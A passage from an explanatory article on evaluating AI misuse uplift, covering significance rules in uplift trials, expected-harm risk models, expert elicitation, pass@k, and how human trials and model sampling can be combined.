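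The rules can miss real uplift or overstate it. Requiring significance in both comparisons makes false alarms rare but real uplift easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the opposite priority, because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm, and they advise against strict corrections for multiple tests. The rules can overstate uplift because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement from revision may come from having another day to work on the plan.

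The framework also compares average ratings, which are a poor guide to how good a plan someone would get by writing ten and keeping the best. Nobody carried out the plans, so the estimated chances of success are expert opinion.

### From uplift to risk

Quantitative risk models use the chance of success as one input to a larger calculation. Murray and colleagues calculate expected harm per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They estimate each figure first without AI and then with it.

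The number of attempts can matter as much as the chance of success. Suppose ten attackers each make two attempts a year at the five-step task. Together they succeed an average of 0.6 times a year without the model and 18.6 times with it. If the model also halves the time an attempt takes, they might make twice as many attempts and succeed about 37 times a year. The five-step calculation does not include that increase.

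To estimate how a model changes each figure, Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one the model can solve. They count a task as solvable only if the model succeeds more than 90% of the time. By that standard, the model in the five-step example can't do any of the steps, even though a user who checks ten samples gets a right answer 97% of the time. The experts may take this checking into account, but Murray and colleagues don't ask them to. Giving the experts pass@k, with k set to the number of samples the user can check, would include it explicitly.

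Expert estimates also vary widely. In an earlier pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked experts how likely a criminal group was to complete one step of a cyberattack (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). The experts started from a baseline of 25% without a model and raised it to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, and the models they had in mind are long out of date.

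Uplift on one part of a task does not necessarily raise the overall risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecast is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it shows why an evaluator should not present an uplift ratio as a risk ratio.

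### Combine trials with sampling

Unlike sampling a model, running a trial shows whether people ask the model useful questions, recognize right answers, give up too early or get misled, and whether they can carry out the physical steps.

But a trial covers only the people who take part and the models available at the time. If one novice in a hundred could complete a task with a model's help, a group of 77 novices would include nobody who could 46% of the time. METR warns that a trial can also understate real-world uplift because people may need months to build tools that make a model more useful, and because participants may be less skilled with models than a determined attacker. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, although images can help with troubleshooting.

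Trials are also slow. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. With sampling, researchers can test a new model in days, measure success rates far below 1%, and compare model versions, prompts and numbers of attempts.

METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each release. The five-step calculation is one way to do this. A trial can measure u, the number of answers people check, and how often they accept a wrong one. These will probably change more slowly than p, which the evaluator can remeasure for each new model. Before the next trial, the evaluator should use the calculation to predict how many people will complete each step. If fewer people complete a step than predicted, the participants' transcripts can show whether the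 model gave no right answer, the user rejected one, or the user couldn't carry it out.
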